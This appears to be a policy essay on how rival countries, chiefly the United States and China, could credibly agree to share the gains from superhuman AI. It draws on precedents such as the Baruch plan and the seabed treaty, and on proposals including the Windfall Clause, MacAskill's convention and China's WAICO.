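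Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If the United States put its own chance of winning the race at 90 per cent and China put its own at 50, the United States would demand at least 81 per cent of the gains and China at least 25, a total of 106 per cent.

On the other hand, cooperation could increase the total gains. Suppose a race has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything, whoever is ahead. To a party indifferent to risk, a 20 per cent chance of winning is then worth only 18 per cent of the gains. Even that party should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, as long as the agreement removes the danger.

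### Why would the winner pay?

The main objection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, is that the winner would no longer have a reason to share. If the United States won and gave China 20 per cent, the value of the American share would fall from 1 to 0.894. If China won against the odds, it would have to give up 80 per cent, and the value of its own share would fall from 1 to 0.447. China's promise to share would therefore be harder to believe.

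The rivals could instead agree that whichever country won would keep 80 per cent. China would then give up only 20 per cent if it won, but the deal would be worth 0.805 to the United States, barely more than the 0.8 it would get by gambling.

A deal does not require complete trust. Under the original split, if China intended to keep its own promise, it would benefit from a deal as long as it thought there was at least a 31 per cent chance that the United States would pay. The United States would need to think there was at least a 47 per cent chance that China would pay. But neither could learn much from the other's signature, because a country that planned to cheat would also sign.

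Other signals could be more informative, but the potential gains are so large that they weaken these signals too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. First, penalties that matter now may not matter to a country with superhuman AI. A government that deposited $1 trillion abroad as a guarantee could willingly forfeit it if its economy was about to grow a hundredfold. Second, intentions can change. The president who makes the promise may have left office before it has to be kept, or may find unlimited power more tempting than expected.

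A leader could also stake his reputation on a public promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so made America richer. Chinese voters could not punish their leaders at all. Foreign governments normally punish a country that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it again, but a dominant country might not need to deal with them.

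Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the leader would abuse it, because a modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war. But a promise to share income is in one respect harder to make credible than a promise not to attack, because a country has to choose to pay every year, while it can sometimes give up the means of attack permanently.

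The winner might pay out of goodwill, since it would give up so little. If world output grew a hundredfold and one country owned it all, 1 per cent would equal everything the world produces now. On the square-root scale, giving that away would reduce the output's value to the owner by only half a per cent. But as rich countries have grown richer, their aid has fallen from about 0.5 per cent of national income in the early 1960s to 0.33 per cent in 2024, although they had promised 0.7.

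### What could bind the winner?

Verification would let the loser know whether it was getting its share of the gains, but would not force the winner to hand that share over. Inspectors would need to see the winner's accounts, and both sides would have to agree on the value of things that nobody sells, such as a missile shield. Verification is more useful if the winner starts sharing early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows down. China gets the right to verify the slowdown, and might also get the previous generation of AI models or a share of American economic growth. The United States has a reason to share in this scenario because China can still carry out its threat.

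Hostages could later provide a similar reason. Medieval kings handed over their sons to guarantee treaties, and a modern state could put its data centres on foreign soil or agree not to defend them against attack. A hostage works only while the winner values it and the loser can seize or destroy it. A data centre would stop working as a hostage once the winner could build others elsewhere or stop an attack.

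Joint ownership of compute would give other countries control of the AI itself. Several governments could own the chips together and divide the digital keys, so none could run the most capable models alone. The chips would have to be spread across several countries, because a single host country could seize them, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The partners would also need to know that no member was secretly running a better AI project.

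MacAskill favours a version of this with a coalition of democracies. Forethought proposes giving members fixed votes, with more for larger countries, under an interim arrangement that they would renegotiate after some years. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty, partly to stop them from stealing the AI or attacking the project. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill calls such a project more feasible than one led by the United Nations, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. It could also leave outsiders with less leverage, because the coalition might contain every important supplier of chips and chipmaking machines.

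AI might also enforce a treaty directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots" that both sides could check, or automated armies that could not break an agreement. The treaty AI would need to control something important, such as the winner's weapons or payment systems, before the winner became dominant. Both sides would also have to be sure that nobody had given it a secret loyalty. If it worked, it might enforce the treaty for ever, even after both countries came to regret it.

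### The atomic bomb and the seabed

Governments have twice tried to put a valuable new technology or resource under international control before countries divided it up. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed a United Nations authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

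The report on which Baruch based his plan recommended spreading the atomic plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would still have their own.

The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Each country was asking the other to trust it during a period when the other would be weaker or less protected. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. AI rivals would face the same question of who gives something up first.

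The seabed is a closer precedent for sharing income. In 1967, before anyone could mine the deep ocean floor commercially, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that its minerals should belong to all humanity. The 1982 law of the sea treaty set up an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. A company that applied for a licence had to propose two sites of equal value, and the Authority would reserve one of them for poorer countries or its own mining company.

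Countries made this agreement before anyone had won, but they already knew who was likely to win. American companies were among the few with the technology, and President Reagan rejected the treaty because it forced them to share that technology and gave the United States too little say. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* attributes the refusal to the lack of weighted voting. Other countries removed the compulsory technology transfer in 1994 and gave large economies more influence, but the US Senate still did not ratify the treaty.

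In April 2025 the United States, the country whose cooperation the Authority most needed, prepared to allow seabed mining without it. President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under American law, and a Canadian company applied within days. The Authority had spent three decades preparing to divide the income from mining. It had issued about 30 contracts for exploration but had not finished its rules for commercial mining, so it had no royalties to share.

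Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, did better. Forethought notes that the United States could have built a satellite network alone but gave up some control in return for the good publicity of an international project. The United States also had a practical reason to cooperate, because international calls need a ground station in the other country. The owner of a superhuman AI might not need foreign partners in this way.

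### Three current proposals

The table compares a promise by companies, a conference of governments and a new international organisation.

| Proposal | Who pays? | What triggers payment? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windfall Clause** | AI companies that sign | Profits equal to a substantial fraction of world output | Courts, under the company's own commitment |
| **Global convention** | Whoever the treaties name | An expert panel decides that an intelligence explosion is beginning, and treaties follow | The United States voluntarily, or a joint AI project |
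| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | Member states pay dues, and others may donate | An annual budget, not AI profits | A council of member states |

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies, long before they have a serious prospect of enormous profits, promise to donate a significant part of them for the benefit of humanity. *Democratising AI* (2023) explains that joining would be voluntary but the promise would then be binding. Suppose a company promised to donate 20 per cent of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output, which is now a threshold of about $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $2.2 trillion, it would owe about $200 billion, nearly as much as all the aid rich countries gave in 2024.

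Companies have a reason to sign a windfall clause early, because a promise about profits they will probably never make costs them little. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that the clause would also shrink the prize companies compete for, which could make them less willing to cut corners on safety. But the promise gets more expensive as the profits get more likely. When OpenAI took its first outside investors in 2019, it limited their returns to 100 times what they put in and said anything more would go to its non-profit parent. In 2025, when enormous profits looked much more likely, it removed the limit and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

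The clause also wouldn't protect foreigners from the company's own government. An American president might restrict payments abroad for national security reasons. A Chinese company could sign the clause too, but the party could forbid it to pay.

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that the United States commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month when an expert panel decides that an intelligence explosion is beginning. During that month, the United States would host a global convention to draft treaties on matters such as space resources, new weapons, and how people would keep any economic power once their labour was obsolete. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and did not try to steal American models.

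MacAskill chose that moment because the danger would be obvious but the United States would not yet be all-powerful, so it would still have to take other countries' threats seriously. He still expects the United States to make most of the decisions. He considers the objection that it could ignore the treaties soon afterwards, and replies that it might choose to honour them, or that the treaties could require an international project to carry out all further AI development. The second reply is stronger, but the United States would have to give up its lead in the month when that lead became most valuable.

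The convention also depends on which country is ahead and by how much. A country leading by less than a month could not pause without risking its lead, and an intelligence explosion that took only days would be over before the delegates met. If China were ahead, it would have to make the commitment instead. MacAskill describes the idea as a work in progress that he does not plan to develop further.

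China has set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO now had 38 founding members. According to Yicai, he also said that WAICO would let all countries share the opportunities and "dividends" of AI.

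The WAICO agreement contains no mechanism for sharing AI profits. According to Magliveras, a professor of international law, WAICO covers only civilian AI and aims to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development (Magliveras, 2026). Members will pay dues on a scale modeled on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also accept donations from companies and individuals, and earn money from joint projects.

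WAICO's council will decide by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, so China could lose a vote. But the agreement gives the other members no right to a Chinese company's profits or the weights of a secret model, so they could not use a vote to claim either. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, quotes a researcher who said that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it.

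WAICO could still help poorer countries get training, cheap services and open models as long as China wants their business and support. It would be much less useful if China built the first superhuman AI and no longer needed either. China could keep the AI's military uses outside WAICO, refuse to share the civilian ones, and leave the organisation after a year's notice.
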